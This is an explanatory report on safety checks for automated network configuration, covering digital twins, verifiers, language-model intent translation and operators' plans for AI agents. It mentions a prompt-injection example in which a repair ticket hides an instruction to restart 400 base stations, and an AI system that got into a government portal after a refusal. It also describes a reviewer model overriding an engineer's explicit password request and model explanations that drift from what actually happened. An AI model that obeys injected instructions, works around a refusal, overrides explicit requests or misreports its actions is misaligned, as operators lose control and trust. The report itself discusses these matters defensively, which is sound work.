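China Telecom built a twin to test configuration changes on its internet networks. According to TM Forum's 2024 blueprint, the twin simulates more than 20 routing protocols on equipment from several manufacturers, predicts how a change will affect routes and link loads, and checks for loops and lost connections. China Telecom had completed a pilot on a city network and a mobile carrier network. TM Forum reports that the twin raised the "accuracy rate" of preventing risky changes by more than 80%, which could mean that it caught more than four in five of them or that it improved on some earlier rate. TM Forum gives no count of false alarms. It also reports that China Telecom expected to avoid $140 million a year in losses by using the twin nationwide.

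TM Forum's *Digital twins take the risk out of network operations* reports newer figures from a TM Forum project on the same problem, whose twin can simulate 6,000 network devices on one virtual machine with a thousandth of the computing load of distributed simulators. The figures don't measure how often the twin's results were correct. TM Forum lists a demonstration for the project by China Telecom's Guangdong branch.

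China Mobile's Fujian branch uses a radio twin, developed with the equipment maker ZTE, in its daily operations. The twin estimates how new antenna settings would affect coverage, capacity and interference, and software then applies the chosen settings automatically. At 25 busy intersections with 30,000 users, average speeds rose from 12 to 18 Mb/s, and complaints fell from five to two per 10,000 users. That is a drop from 15 complaints to 6, which could be partly due to chance. China Mobile also reports a 70% shorter optimization cycle and about 25% lower labor costs. The blueprint doesn't compare these intersections with others that engineers tuned by hand, or the twin's predictions with the actual results.

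Engineers can also use a twin to rehearse undoing a change. The IETF's *Intelligent operation and maintenance practices and reflections*, a set of slides from a 2026 meeting, describes a simulator that splits a planned switch-over into small steps and can reverse the completed ones, starting with the latest. This could reveal an irreversible step before an engineer takes it on the live network.

### When the copy is out of date

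Suppose a town connects to the rest of the network through a northern link and a southern link. Engineers want to take the northern link out of service for repairs.

| Time | Live network | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Both links work | Software copies the network |
| 02:05 | Both links work | Test passes: the southern link can carry all the traffic, so an engineer approves the change |
| 02:10 | The southern link fails; traffic moves to the northern link | Still shows both links working |
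| 02:15 | Software takes the northern link out of service, and the town loses its connection | Still shows the town connected |

Even if the twin modeled the routers perfectly, the town would still go offline, because the test checked the network as it was at 02:00.

Such a coincidence is rare for a single change. If the southern link fails once a year on average, the chance that it fails in a given 15-minute window is about 1 in 35,000. But Google's long-distance network has thousands of configuration changes a day. If 1,000 changes a day each depended on one such link, a failure would fall within the window about once every five weeks. Cutting the window to one minute would reduce this to about once every 17 months.

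Zhou and colleagues list synchronization among the main difficulties of building a digital twin. For example, a failed link doesn't arrive as a change request, so Aether's re-checks would not help until Aether had imported the new state.

As in the Amazon and Statesman examples, the remedies are some spare capacity and a condition on the command, in this case "take the northern link out only if the southern link is up". If the 02:05 test had required the town to stay connected after one more failure, the change would not have passed until engineers provided a third route.

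### A prediction, a bound and a proof

A digital twin with current data can serve as a world model, the part of a guaranteed-safe system that represents an action's effects. The kind of output the twin produces determines whether it can support a proof.

The hospital's video has a delay limit of 50 ms. Its signal spends 9 ms traveling and crosses three links of 1 Gb/s each. A learned model might predict a total delay of 14 ms. Adding 30% for error gives about 18 ms, which is still well under the limit, but 30% is an average error and some predictions miss by more.

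Network calculus instead calculates the worst-case delay from limits on the traffic. Suppose the traffic entering each link never exceeds a burst of 20 megabits plus a steady 800 Mb/s. The link can clear the burst at 1,000 Mb/s, so no packet waits longer than 20/1,000 of a second, or 20 ms. The bound for the whole route is 3 × 20 + 9 = 69 ms. This exceeds the delay limit, so the method can't prove that the route meets it, even if no real packet ever takes more than 30 ms.

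*From Simulation to Deep Learning* (Güemes-Palau, Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes this as a common weakness. Early versions of network calculus tend to give bounds that are too pessimistic, and more complex versions can take too much computing to be practical. An operator can sometimes change the network so that the limit can be proved. If equipment at the edge capped bursts at 10 megabits per link, the bound would fall to 39 ms and the limit would hold for as long as the equipment enforced the cap.

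A proof also has to cover every situation in its scope, whereas a test covers only those that somebody ran. Krentsel and colleagues narrow this gap by emulating the routers, extracting the resulting forwarding tables and using Batfish to check every possible packet against them. This avoids hand-written routing rules but covers only one state of the network at a time. A network with 50 links has 1,225 possible pairs of link failures, and emulating them one after another at 3 minutes each would take about 61 hours. A formal model can often cover all of them in one analysis, but its hand-written rules are less reliable than emulation.

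| Kind of twin | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model of forwarding | No packet in the model breaks the invariant | Whether real routers follow the model; delay |
| Network calculus | Delay stays under the bound if the traffic keeps to its limits | Whether the traffic does so |
| Emulation plus exhaustive check | No packet breaks the invariant in the extracted tables | Other failures, other message timing, hardware faults |
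| Packet simulation | The limit held for the simulated traffic | All other traffic |
| Learned model | The predicted value was within the limit | The size of the error in this case |

A single realistic failure in packet simulation or a learned model's predictions is good reason to reject a change, but passing these tests doesn't prove that the change is safe. A learned model that takes 2.4 seconds per prediction can compare 1,500 candidate changes in an hour. The candidate with the lowest predicted delay is often one whose delay the model has underestimated, so an operator should simulate that candidate separately and measure its delay again after deployment.

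Emulation can reveal faults that nobody thought to put in a model. *A Composable Emulation Framework for Whitebox Switches* (Miao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers used its switch emulator to troubleshoot 97.5% of 203 issues in one year. At Google, one manufacturer's router sent an unusual but valid route announcement that crashed the routing software on another manufacturer's router, causing a partial outage. An emulated network that received the same announcement could have reproduced the crash, but a formal model built from the protocol's rules would not have predicted it, because the announcement was valid.

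## Turning an engineer's words into policy that can be checked

Tests on a digital twin and formal verification both need someone to write down what counts as a pass. A verifier can prove that a configuration meets a formal policy, but not that the policy is what the engineer meant. In Ericsson's antenna shield, for example, the formulas required something different from their English descriptions. Engineers usually think and write in ordinary language, so researchers have built systems that translate a sentence into a policy and try to catch misunderstandings.

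### Lumi and a sentence about a dorm

An early system of this kind was Lumi, a prototype for university networks that predates the spread of large language models. Jacobs, Pfitscher and colleagues (2021), in *Hey, Lumi! Using Natural Language for Intent-Based Network Management*, follow the request "Inspect traffic for the dorm" through its four stages:

1. Extract: a neural network labels the words that matter. It labels "inspect" as a request for deep packet inspection (DPI), which examines the contents of packets, and "the dorm" as the target.
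2. Assemble: software combines the labels into a statement in Nile, an intermediate language that people can read. The result is "add middlebox('dpi') for endpoint('dorm')", where a middlebox is a device that inspects or filters passing traffic. Nile's grammar requires a target, so if the engineer had left it out, Lumi would have asked for one.
3. Confirm: Lumi shows the Nile version and asks, "Is this right?" If the engineer says no, Lumi asks what it missed and adds the corrected example to its training data.
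4. Compile: Lumi looks up the dorm's addresses, 10.1.2.0 to 10.1.2.255, and writes a program in a network language called Merlin. Merlin's compiler then produces the rules for the switches.

A misunderstanding can go unnoticed through all four stages. The Merlin program in the paper sends packets bound for the dorm to the inspection device, but not packets leaving the dorm. An engineer looking for infected laptops that send spam would need the opposite. The Nile version doesn't specify a direction, so this engineer could read it carefully and still confirm it. A verifier that compared the switches with the Merlin program would find nothing wrong. Nile can express direction with "from" and "to", but the engineer has to think of including it.

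Jacobs and colleagues tested the first stage on 200 requests, 150 they wrote themselves and 50 from the published network policies of US universities. After training on three quarters of the requests, Lumi found 96.9% of the labels in the rest, and 99.2% of the labels it assigned were correct. These figures count individual labels, but a request contains several, and missing one can change its meaning. In another test, where Lumi learned from its mistakes as it went, about one request in five still needed correction.

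Lumi's user study had 26 participants, including students, faculty and campus network engineers. Each had five tasks, such as limiting guests' bandwidth for file sharing or blocking a website in the student labs. Fourteen participants finished all five tasks and nine finished four. Lumi had trouble with times of day, such as "from 4pm to 7pm". Participants confirmed 89.5% of the intents that Lumi assembled and rejected the rest. Their feedback fixed slightly more than half of the rejected intents. Most participants (88.5%) said they would use Lumi by itself or alongside ordinary commands.

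### Clashes with earlier requests

A clear request can still clash with one already in force. *Establishing Trust for Using Natural Language for Intent-Based Networking* (Jacobs, Pfitscher and colleagues, 2025) adds a stage to Lumi that looks for such clashes after the engineer has confirmed an intent. In the paper's example, Lumi is already inspecting the dorm's traffic when an engineer asks it to block traffic for the servers that uses UDP, a way of sending packets common in video calls. The two requests name different parts of the campus, but their routes share some links, so the block would also drop the dorm's UDP traffic.

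The new stage is a classifier trained on 10,000 artificial pairs of intents. The researchers tested it on 213 pairs of real policies, each pair from a single university, and judged by hand that nine of the pairs clashed. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed clashes and false alarms and is at most 1, was 0.947. It fell to just under 0.8 on a larger set that also paired policies from different universities.

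The right answers are partly a matter of opinion. In 2021 the same group examined 213 pairs from the same collection and considered most of the apparent contradictions harmless. For example, limits of 10 gigabytes a week and 5 gigabytes a day can both apply.

### Clarify and the exam hall

Software can find overlaps between access list rules exactly, without a classifier. An access list is a series of rules that allow or block packets. A router applies only the first rule that matches a packet, so the effect of a new rule depends on its place in the list.

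*Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations* (2025) gives the example of a university that wants to block ChatGPT in all exam areas during finals. Suppose that the router for one exam hall already has these rules:

1. Allow supervisors' computers to reach any address.
2. Block gaming sites for everyone.
3. Allow the computers of students with approved assistive software to reach any address.
4. Allow everyone in the hall to reach any address.

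The new rule blocks every computer in the hall from reaching ChatGPT. It could have four different effects:

| Position of the new rule | Supervisors | Students with assistive software | Other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above rule 1 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Between rules 1 and 3 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Between rules 3 and 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Below rule 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

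If the formal policy is that students without assistive software can't reach ChatGPT, a verifier would accept any of the first three positions. A better language model might guess which one the engineer intended, but the request doesn't include that information.

Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, propose a system called Clarify that gets the answer from the engineer. The prototype handles only rules about route announcements, and it can place them only at the top or bottom of a list. Their full method would work like this in the exam hall:

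1. A language model, GPT-4 in the prototype, writes the new rule without regard to the existing ones. It also writes a short formal description of what the rule should do.
2. The engineer checks the description, and the verifier Batfish proves that the rule matches it.
3. Software finds the existing rules that overlap with the new one, which are 1, 3 and 4. Rule 2 is about other websites, so it doesn't matter which side of it the new rule is on.
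4. Software takes the middle overlapping rule, rule 3, and shows the engineer a case that depends on the order. A student with assistive software opens ChatGPT. Should the router allow this or block it?
5. If the engineer chooses "allow", the new rule belongs below rule 3, and the next question is about a student without the software. If the engineer now chooses "block", the new rule goes between rules 3 and 4.

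With k overlapping rules, there are k + 1 possible positions, and each answer eliminates about half of them. The engineer therefore answers at most log₂(k + 1) questions, rounded up. That is two questions in the exam hall and seven for a list with 100 overlapping rules.

The method assumes that one position for the new rule can give the engineer everything they want. If the engineer wanted to exempt students with assistive software but not supervisors, the rule would have to be both below rule 3 and above rule 1, which is impossible. After the first answer, Clarify would never ask about supervisors, who would keep their access.

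The second step can also miss errors, because GPT-4 writes both the rule and the description from the same request. If it misreads the request in the same way both times, the rule matches the description and Batfish's proof succeeds. Only the engineer can then catch the mistake, by reading the description.

Overlapping rules are common. Mondal and colleagues examined 237 access lists from a large cloud provider and found them in 69, of which 48 had more than 20 overlaps each. Of 11,088 access lists on a university campus, 37.7% contained rules that overlapped and required opposite actions. That share drops to about 18.6% without the simplest cases, where one rule falls entirely within another, such as an exception followed by a general ban.

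Mondal and colleagues tried Clarify on an artificial network, writing route rules for three routers. GPT-4 got every rule right the first time, but Clarify still needed 17 answers about where to put them. This supports their argument that ambiguity remains even when the model makes no errors. But they call the system a "toy demonstration" and say it needs much more experience with real engineers.

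### Confucius at Meta

Meta uses language models for network management in production. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Confucius, a framework on which Meta's teams build applications. Confucius had been running for two years and supported more than 60 applications.

Confucius represents each job as a graph of steps without loops, where a step can depend on earlier ones. A job to take a switch out of service might look up the switch, check the spare capacity, and only then move the traffic. The graph helps the agents plan, and they work with Meta's existing management tools.

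For critical operations, Confucius relies on Meta's existing network validation methods. It adds its own validation framework to prevent regressions, where an update breaks something that used to work. Its standard building blocks for exchanges between people and models can involve an engineer in a job, but they don't guarantee that an engineer approves every change.

Two years of use and 60 applications are good evidence that a framework like Confucius is useful in a very large network. But these numbers don't measure correctness, including how often Confucius misunderstood a request. An application that only answers questions also counts the same as one that changes routers.

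### A reviewer, a test network and a proof

Most research systems have fewer layers of checking. In *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca (2025) compare ten systems that use language models for configuration, including their own. By their count, two verify the configuration before deployment, six try it in an emulated or simulated network, and none does both. Their comparison doesn't cover whether an engineer confirms the system's interpretation of the request.

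A language model can also do the checking. *Config But Verify! ReGeNet* (Zilberman, Krief and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to write the changes and a second agent, built on the same model, to review them. They repeat this until the reviewer approves. In one example, an engineer asks for three more workstations in a lab where the switch has no free ports. The first agent proposes connecting them directly to the department's router. The reviewer flags this as poor design and suggests adding a switch. A formal verifier would flag it only if someone had written down that design rule.

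A third language model scored the results from 0 to 100 on ten exercises based on training material for network engineers. The two models tested, both from 2025, had these average scores:

| Model | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.26 | 88.25 |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 87.62 | 87.43 |

The review raised the first model's score by 0.99 points, but the change in the second model's score was not statistically significant. Zilberman and colleagues suggest that a reviewer from a different model family would give a more independent opinion. The scores are also somewhat noisy. The researchers analyzed 32 cases in which review had lowered the score and attributed a quarter of them to inconsistent scoring.

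In ten of those 32 cases, the reviewer found a real problem but suggested a bad fix. In six, it recommended stronger security than the task called for. For example, one engineer's request specified a plain-text password, but after the review the configuration contained a scrambled one. That may be safer, but the device no longer matches what the engineer asked for and expects. Zilberman and colleagues call this an operational risk and want the system to alert engineers whenever the reviewer overrides an explicit request.

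Nobody loaded ReGeNet's configurations onto a device or emulator. A simple test could have exposed the most common failure the researchers found, which was an incomplete change, such as an access list that the agent wrote but never applied.

In *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis*, Qi, Yu and Huang (2025) give a language model a map of a network and a similar example that is known to work. The model writes a configuration, and software tests it by building the network out of containers (in effect, lightweight virtual machines). The software checks whether interfaces are up, whether neighboring routers have connected, and whether selected endpoints can reach each other. If a check fails, the model gets a report and tries again, up to 20 times.

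Of 628 test cases, 54.0% passed within five attempts and 88.2% within 20. Without the similar example, 71.8% passed within 20 attempts. Half of the attempts took 6.5 seconds or less, including the tests.

Repeated attempts against the same tests increase the chance that a wrong configuration passes. If the model never finds the right configuration for some network, and each wrong one has a 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in 20 independent attempts is 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Qi and colleagues leave invariants and simulated failures for future work. GraphCue starts from a network map and a list of constraints, so its pass rate doesn't measure whether it can interpret an engineer's sentence.

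A formal verifier doesn't depend on a choice of test packets, but someone has to supply the policy. *MeshAgent* (Zhou, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) reduces that work by extracting invariants from sample queries and using them to guide and check a language model's output. If no sample query involves students who use assistive software, though, there may be no invariant that protects them.

In the exam hall, the three kinds of checker would miss different errors:

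| Error | Language-model reviewer | Test network | Formal verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The access list exists, but nobody applied it | May notice | Catches it if a test opens ChatGPT from the hall | Catches it if the policy says the hall can't reach ChatGPT |
| The rule omits one of ChatGPT's address ranges | Notices only if it knows the range | Catches it only if a test uses that range | Misses it if the policy omits the same range |
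| The rule blocks students whom the engineer meant to exempt | May ask, or may guess | Misses it unless a test covers them | Misses it unless the policy covers them |
| A bug in the router's software ignores the rule | Misses it | Catches it if the test network runs the same software | Misses it |

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, recommends that the language model resolve ambiguities and propose structured candidates, and that conventional tools make the final decision on whether a candidate is correct. The survey finds that existing studies don't justify letting such systems configure production networks without restrictions. In the exam hall, this division of work would catch a list that nobody applied, but it would help with the exemption only if the language model recognized the ambiguity and asked about it.

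### What an engineer's "yes" is worth

Lumi and Clarify both depend on the engineer to catch a misreading. Jacobs and colleagues take the 89.5% confirmation rate in Lumi's study as a sign that Lumi usually interpreted intents correctly, but it could also mean that people tend to say yes. Suppose that participants confirm 90 of 100 intents and reject ten that are wrong. The confirmation rate would be 90% whether those ten were the only mistakes or the participants had missed another ten.

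The task results help a little, because a participant could finish a task only if Lumi had the right labels. But the study doesn't report how many confirmed intents were wrong. The participants also had an advantage over working engineers, because the researchers had just told them what each task should achieve.

The type of question also affects whether the engineer catches a mistake. When Lumi mistranslates "Inspect traffic for students in the dorms", it may show a Nile statement that mentions students but not dorms, and the engineer has to notice the omission. Someone who always answers yes will approve every such mistake. With Clarify, the engineer chooses between two outcomes, so there is no "yes" to click out of habit. A careless engineer can still guess, but would put the exam hall's new rule in the right place only one time in four. Clarify also shows just one example for each choice,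 though the answer applies to every other packet that both rules match, including some the engineer may not have considered.

According to a draft on language-model agents hosted by the IETF (2026), humans need to be involved because changes can affect a network's availability and security. Engineers might review changes more carefully if they had fewer to review. ReGeNet's reviewer objected to the first version in about 20% of cases, and those versions scored lower on average than the ones it approved immediately. An operator could send such cases to an engineer, but this would miss misunderstandings that the writer and reviewer share.

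None of this measures how many errors engineers catch. An operator could test this directly by planting known mistakes in the statements its engineers confirm and counting how many they reject. It could use requests that can't reach the live network. The engineers' approval would be a useful gate if they rejected 19 of 20 planted mistakes, but the operator would need to rely on other checks if they rejected only five.

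## AI agents in operators' plans since 2024

Lumi and Clarify require an engineer to confirm their interpretation. Operators are now planning for AI agents that would find a fault, choose a remedy and apply it without human approval. TM Forum's Level 4 blueprint of November 2024 assigned most tasks to "systems", a term that covers both fixed rules and learned models. By 2026, the plans assigned much of this work to AI agents and discussed at length what those agents must be unable to do.

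In 2025, TM Forum introduced its AI-Native Blueprint, a program for moving AI from isolated pilots into daily operations. TechAfrica News (2026) reports that the first three projects followed in March 2026, and one covers the security of interactions between agents. Contributors include AT&T, China Telecom, Telstra, T-Mobile and Verizon.

### NGMN's route to Level 4

NGMN, the operators' alliance that pushed for self-organizing networks in the 2000s, published its position in *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (August 2026). NGMN says most operators are at Level 2 or 3 and hope to reach Level 4 over the next few years, starting with the most valuable scenarios. It expects agents to make recommendations or work under supervision at first, then act alone within set bounds, and eventually work in teams across the whole network.

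An operator could install software capable of Level 4 and run it for a while in a supervised mode, which NGMN describes as effectively Level 3. Moving to Level 4 would then require a change of permissions but no change to the software. That change would be easy to make and reverse, but an operator could also make it without any technical improvement.

NGMN wants the agents to use today's controllers and radio apps as "precision tools" with a limited scope, rather than replace them. An agent might decide that a district needs more capacity and then call an existing tilt optimizer, which keeps its own limits. Those limits protect against some bad commands, but an agent could still cause a conflict between two tools that each work correctly, like the load-balancing and handover functions that kept resetting the same threshold.

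NGMN illustrates the plan with a fault that starts from a customer's complaint:

1. A coordinating agent reads the ticket and asks an agent for the radio network to investigate.
2. The radio agent delegates to more specialized agents and reports a probable cause, with limited confidence.
3. The coordinating agent asks a second agent to examine the core network, and this agent suggests a different cause.
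4. The coordinating agent compares the two accounts and settles any conflict between the proposed repairs.
5. The repair goes ahead, and the agents check that service has recovered. If someone has to visit the site, an AI assistant helps the field engineer.

In the fifth step, low-risk repairs run automatically. High-risk repairs involve a person either "in the loop", for example to approve the repair, or "on the loop", which NGMN defines as playing a role only in exceptional circumstances. With a person only "on the loop", a high-risk repair could go ahead without anyone's approval. Neither NGMN's paper nor TM Forum's blueprint defines "high-risk".

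### Permissions that expire

NGMN wants every agent to have a verifiable identity that never changes, so that records of its actions are always linked to the right agent. Otherwise, the alliance warns in Fierce Network's *NGMN*, operators could have unapproved agents that nobody can trace. The alliance does not know how many operators already use such identities.

The identity has very few permanent access rights. NGMN applies the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its current task requires, and wants that access to expire after a set time. For example, a repair agent might get permission to restart only the base station with the hung control card, from the comparison of Levels 3 and 4, within the next ten minutes. In a prompt injection attack, someone could hide an instruction to restart all 400 stations in the city in a customer's ticket. The agent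 might follow it, but the other 399 stations would reject the command.

The permission would not stop the agent from restarting the right station during an emergency call, so NGMN adds checks on the content of a command. An input guardrail screens the request and might catch the hidden instruction. A policy engine then applies the operator's rules, which could include one about calls in progress. An output guardrail inspects the final command before it reaches the network, because a language model can make a sound decision and still write the wrong station number.

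These controls have to sit outside the agent, since an agent may work around a refusal. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, cites a recent incident in which an AI system got into an Australian government portal after its first request was denied.

### Testing, stopping and keeping records

NGMN wants an agent tested in a sandbox before it joins others on the network. The agent should also try each change on a digital twin before carrying it out, and NGMN would like such twins to become a mandatory layer of validation. The value of that rule depends on how accurately the twin judges changes. Aether, for instance, rejected about half of the correct changes in its evaluation, so an operator that made such rejections binding would block many useful changes.

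During a change, monitoring software should watch both the agent and the network. If either behaves abnormally, the software should contain the agent and roll back its work. Engineers also need a kill-switch, which NGMN specifies must trigger an orderly shutdown because an abrupt one could cause damage. For example, an agent that halts halfway through moving traffic from an old link to a new one may leave customers on a link that is about to close.

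NGMN acknowledges that many of the dashboards engineers would need to approve, correct or stop agents do not exist yet. It also finds that current standards give little guidance on how agents should hand a problem to an engineer, which could lead each operator to improvise its own safety practices.

After the change, the agent should leave a log and an explanation of its decision. The log is better evidence because operators can check its commands and measurements against the devices, while a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with what happened in the network. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* calls this "narrative drift" and recommends scoring agents on the evidence they collected.

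NGMN would also give each agent a trust score that rises with good performance, and agents with higher scores would get more autonomy. This could repeat the mistake of Rogers's risk algorithm, because an agent that has restarted 300 base stations without a problem might still mishandle a route filter. A separate score for each kind of task would be safer.

NGMN points out that an agent that keeps learning may no longer pass a test it passed last month. Its past successes are therefore partly those of an earlier version. NGMN also reports that the industry is still debating how to measure trustworthiness and whether agents should need something like a driver's license.

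NGMN does not write standards, and its paper is not binding. The paper lists twelve gaps in existing standards, two of which directly affect safety. No common framework covers an agent's identity and rights across different parts of a network, and agents from different vendors lack shared definitions, so they may interpret the same data differently. NGMN advises standards bodies to treat safe execution, fallback and rollback as "first-class requirements".

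### Technical checks and governance

In September 2026, TM Forum also urged operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions, according to *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026). A group of its members had demonstrated one way to do this at its DTW Ignite event that June, using "zero-trust" agents, which the network does not trust by default and checks whenever they act.

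The demonstration had four parts. Identity controls admit only approved agents, policy controls check each action against the agent's permissions, observability tools show what each agent does as it runs, and an evidence store keeps proof of critical actions. Patricia Díez Muñoz, responsible for network security at Telefónica, says in TM Forum's account that operators must be able to verify who is acting, control what is allowed and prove what happened. The project aims to bring agents into governed production within hours.

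TM Forum's account gives no test results, such as how many forbidden actions the agents attempted or how many got through. The four parts also mainly govern what agents are allowed to do. If an approved agent removes a filter it has permission to remove, the core routers can fail even though all four parts work perfectly. TM Forum's *Turning agentic AI into a safe scalable operational capability* describes another project at the same event that also combines policy control and audits with human oversight.

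In October 2026, TM Forum announced a multi-year program with the consulting firm Accenture to develop a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification. Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* says the certification will help companies introduce technologies such as interactions between agents. It will assess how mature an operator's governance is, how well prepared its staff are, and who answers for the results, according to TeleSemana's *TM Forum y Accenture preparan una certificación de gobernanza de IA* (2026). The announcement gave no launch date.

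TM Forum justifies the program with research in which 72% of operators considered their AI trustworthy but only 14% could verify it. If the 14% are all among the 72%, about one in five of the confident operators can verify their AI's trustworthiness. A certificate could lead the others to keep better records, but it would not show whether a particular agent's next change is safe. Even an operator with excellent procedures can have a verifier that does not account for routes.

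The proposals of NGMN and TM Forum therefore mix controls that software can enforce on each change with controls on how a company is run:

| Control | Kind | What it can establish before a change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Technical | An approved agent sent the command |
| Expiring permissions | Technical | The command belongs to the agent's task |
| Guardrails and policy engine | Technical | The command breaks none of the written rules |
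| Trial on a digital twin | Technical | The change does no visible harm on the twin |
| Approval of high-risk steps | Governance, enforced by a technical block | An engineer accepts the change |
| Trust score | Governance, based on technical records | The agent's earlier actions went well |
| Audit log | Technical record that supports governance | Nothing, but it helps to explain a failure later |
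| Planned certification | Governance | The operator has procedures and prepared staff |

Only the trial on a digital twin necessarily tests how the change would affect the network. A policy engine also does this if someone has given it invariants and a network model to test them on.

### What operators' agents do unaided

Reports differ on how many operators use AI agents in production. PYMNTS's *More Than Half of Telecoms Run AI Agents in Production* cites a Google Cloud report in which 56% of telecom executives said their companies did. But in August 2026, Okeleke's *Agentic AI in telecoms* (2026) found that most operators were still piloting agents. Her earlier report for the research firm Analysys Mason, *Agentic AI* (Okeleke, 2026), attributed this to skills shortages, scattered data and immature governance.

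Both findings can be true. An operator with one agent answering customers' questions and twenty network agents in trials counts as a user in the first and could count as a pilot in the second. Google Cloud sells the technology, and its figure doesn't show how many of the agents can change a network. In November, Pearce described agents more cautiously, as analyzing data, finding faults and recommending actions, with independent decisions still a longer-term aim.

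The following cases cover a wide range of authority:

| Operator | What the software does without an engineer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom | Watches the radio network, detects anomalies and starts corrective actions | In live systems |
| NBN Co, with Ericsson | Predicts one kind of radio disturbance, applies a fix and can reverse it | Validated at Level 4 for one service |
| China Mobile, Fujian branch | Applies antenna settings chosen with a digital twin | In daily operation |
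| T-Mobile | Would have agents throughout the network optimize it together | Vision |

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian is the clearest case of an agent acting on a live network. The operator told PYMNTS that diagnosis and correction now take minutes instead of about an hour. But "correction" could mean anything from opening a repair ticket to changing a transmitter's settings, and the time saved doesn't show how often the agent chose the wrong correction.

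NBN Co's agent has a narrower task, so engineers can list the fixes it might apply and test each one. China Mobile's software also has a limited set of actions, though TM Forum doesn't describe it as an agent.

T-Mobile's ambition is much broader. In March 2026, its chief technology officer, John Saw, spoke of turning the network into "essentially a giant agentic AI platform", Fierce Network reports. Every element in such a network would have agents that work with the others. Nobody could list all the combinations of actions in advance, so the operator would need a gate that judges each change as it is proposed.

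### A gate that returns "allow" or "deny"

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* sets out such a gate as a mathematical function:

g(a, E, Π, I) → allow or deny.

Here a is the proposed action, E is the evidence the agent has collected, Π is the operator's policy and I is the set of invariants. The agent can't change anything in the network except through this function. In a more concrete version, the gate allows an action only if all three of these conditions hold:

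- The action complies with the policy.
- A verifier confirms that the invariants hold after the action.
- The action's risk score is no higher than a limit θ, which depends on how much autonomy the agent has.

The survey suggests this formula for the score:

Risk = α × Blast + β × Novelty + γ × (1 − Coverage).

Blast estimates how much of the network the action could affect, Novelty estimates how much the action differs from changes known to be safe, and Coverage estimates how thoroughly the checks test the settings it touches. The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ.

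Suppose that two links of 10 Gb/s each connect a town to the core network, and that the first has begun to corrupt packets. An agent proposes to move its traffic to the second link and then shut it down. The inputs, with invented numbers, are:

- Evidence: error counts from both ends of the first link, and loads of 4 Gb/s on the first link and 3 Gb/s on the second.
- Policy: the agent may shut down only one link in the region at a time.
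- Invariants: the town stays connected, and no link runs above 80% of capacity.

The second link would carry 7 Gb/s, or 70% of its capacity, so the invariants hold. Let the weights be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, with Blast at 0.2, Novelty at 0.1 and Coverage at 0.9. The risk score is then 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.15. With a limit of 0.25, the gate allows the action. Small differences in the situation would change the result:

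| Situation | Policy | Load on second link | Risk score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Met | 70% | 0.15 | Allow |
| Evening, with loads of 6 and 4 Gb/s | Met | 100% | 0.15 | Deny |
| Another link in the region is already down | Broken | 70% | 0.15 | Deny |
| Checks cover only 30% of the settings | Met | 70% | 0.33 | Deny |

In the last row, the verifier has found no problems, but it has checked too little of the agent's proposed changes. The survey recommends reducing an agent's autonomy in such cases.

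A refusal isn't automatically safe, because in the evening the faulty link keeps corrupting packets while the agent looks for an alternative or passes the problem to an engineer with the evidence it has collected. The survey also calls for the invariants to hold at every moment of a change, so here the agent must move the traffic before shutting the link down.

Evidence is one of the gate's four inputs, but none of the three conditions in the concrete version uses it. If an operator programmed those conditions as printed, the gate would not check the age or source of the measurements. Elsewhere the survey does require evidence, and sorts sources into authoritative ones, such as a signed configuration; advisory ones, such as a manual; and untrusted ones, such as chat messages. Untrusted sources may suggest an explanation but must not drive a change without an independent check.

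The town's links show why a fourth condition is worth adding. Suppose a message in the evening's repair ticket claims that the second link now has a capacity of 100 Gb/s. A verifier that accepted this figure would calculate a load of 10% and pass a change that fills the link. The gate should take the capacity from the router or the equipment inventory and reject evidence older than a set limit.

### What "allow" does not guarantee

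Like a network verifier's proof, "allow" covers only the properties checked, in the model used. The survey lists four ways in which an allowed action can still go wrong. Each could cut off the town:

- The model leaves something out. Both links run through the same duct, and a construction crew is digging there.
- The evidence is stale. The second link failed after the agent read its load.
- The checker has a bug. It adds up the loads incorrectly.
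- The equipment doesn't do what the agent told it to. The router shuts down the first link but ignores the command to move the traffic.

Better invariants would not help with the last three problems. For those, the operator needs fresh measurements, a well-tested checker and a way to notice and undo a failed change. The survey presents its formulas as a template, and nobody has yet measured how well a complete gate of this kind works.

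Of the 185 works in the review, only 13 describe a language-model system working on operational tasks. Eight of these systems can only read data and diagnose problems. The other five can propose changes or make limited ones, and four of them were tried in controlled settings such as a testbed. None was tested through the full sequence of proposing a change, verifying it independently, carrying it out and rolling it back.

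### STRATUS and the rule against making things worse

In 2025, Chen, Pan and colleagues introduced STRATUS, an agent system for repairing cloud services. Separate agents detect, diagnose and repair a failure, and a fixed state machine determines which agent may act next. Rollback is central to the system. Under a rule called "transactional no-regression", STRATUS treats a series of repair steps as one transaction and undoes the whole series if the service is less healthy at the end than it was at the beginning.

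Imagine a web service on which 100 requests a minute are failing:

1. STRATUS records the state of the service before the repair.
2. The repair agent starts a second copy of a program. STRATUS notes how to undo this: stop the copy.
3. The agent directs all users to the new copy. STRATUS places the undo for this step on top of the first: direct the users back.
4. STRATUS measures the result. If 20 requests a minute now fail, the repair stands. If 140 fail, STRATUS undoes the steps, starting with the latest, and the agent can try something else.

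The order matters because stopping the new copy first would cut off the users still on it. Undoing a failed attempt also removes what it left behind before the next one starts.

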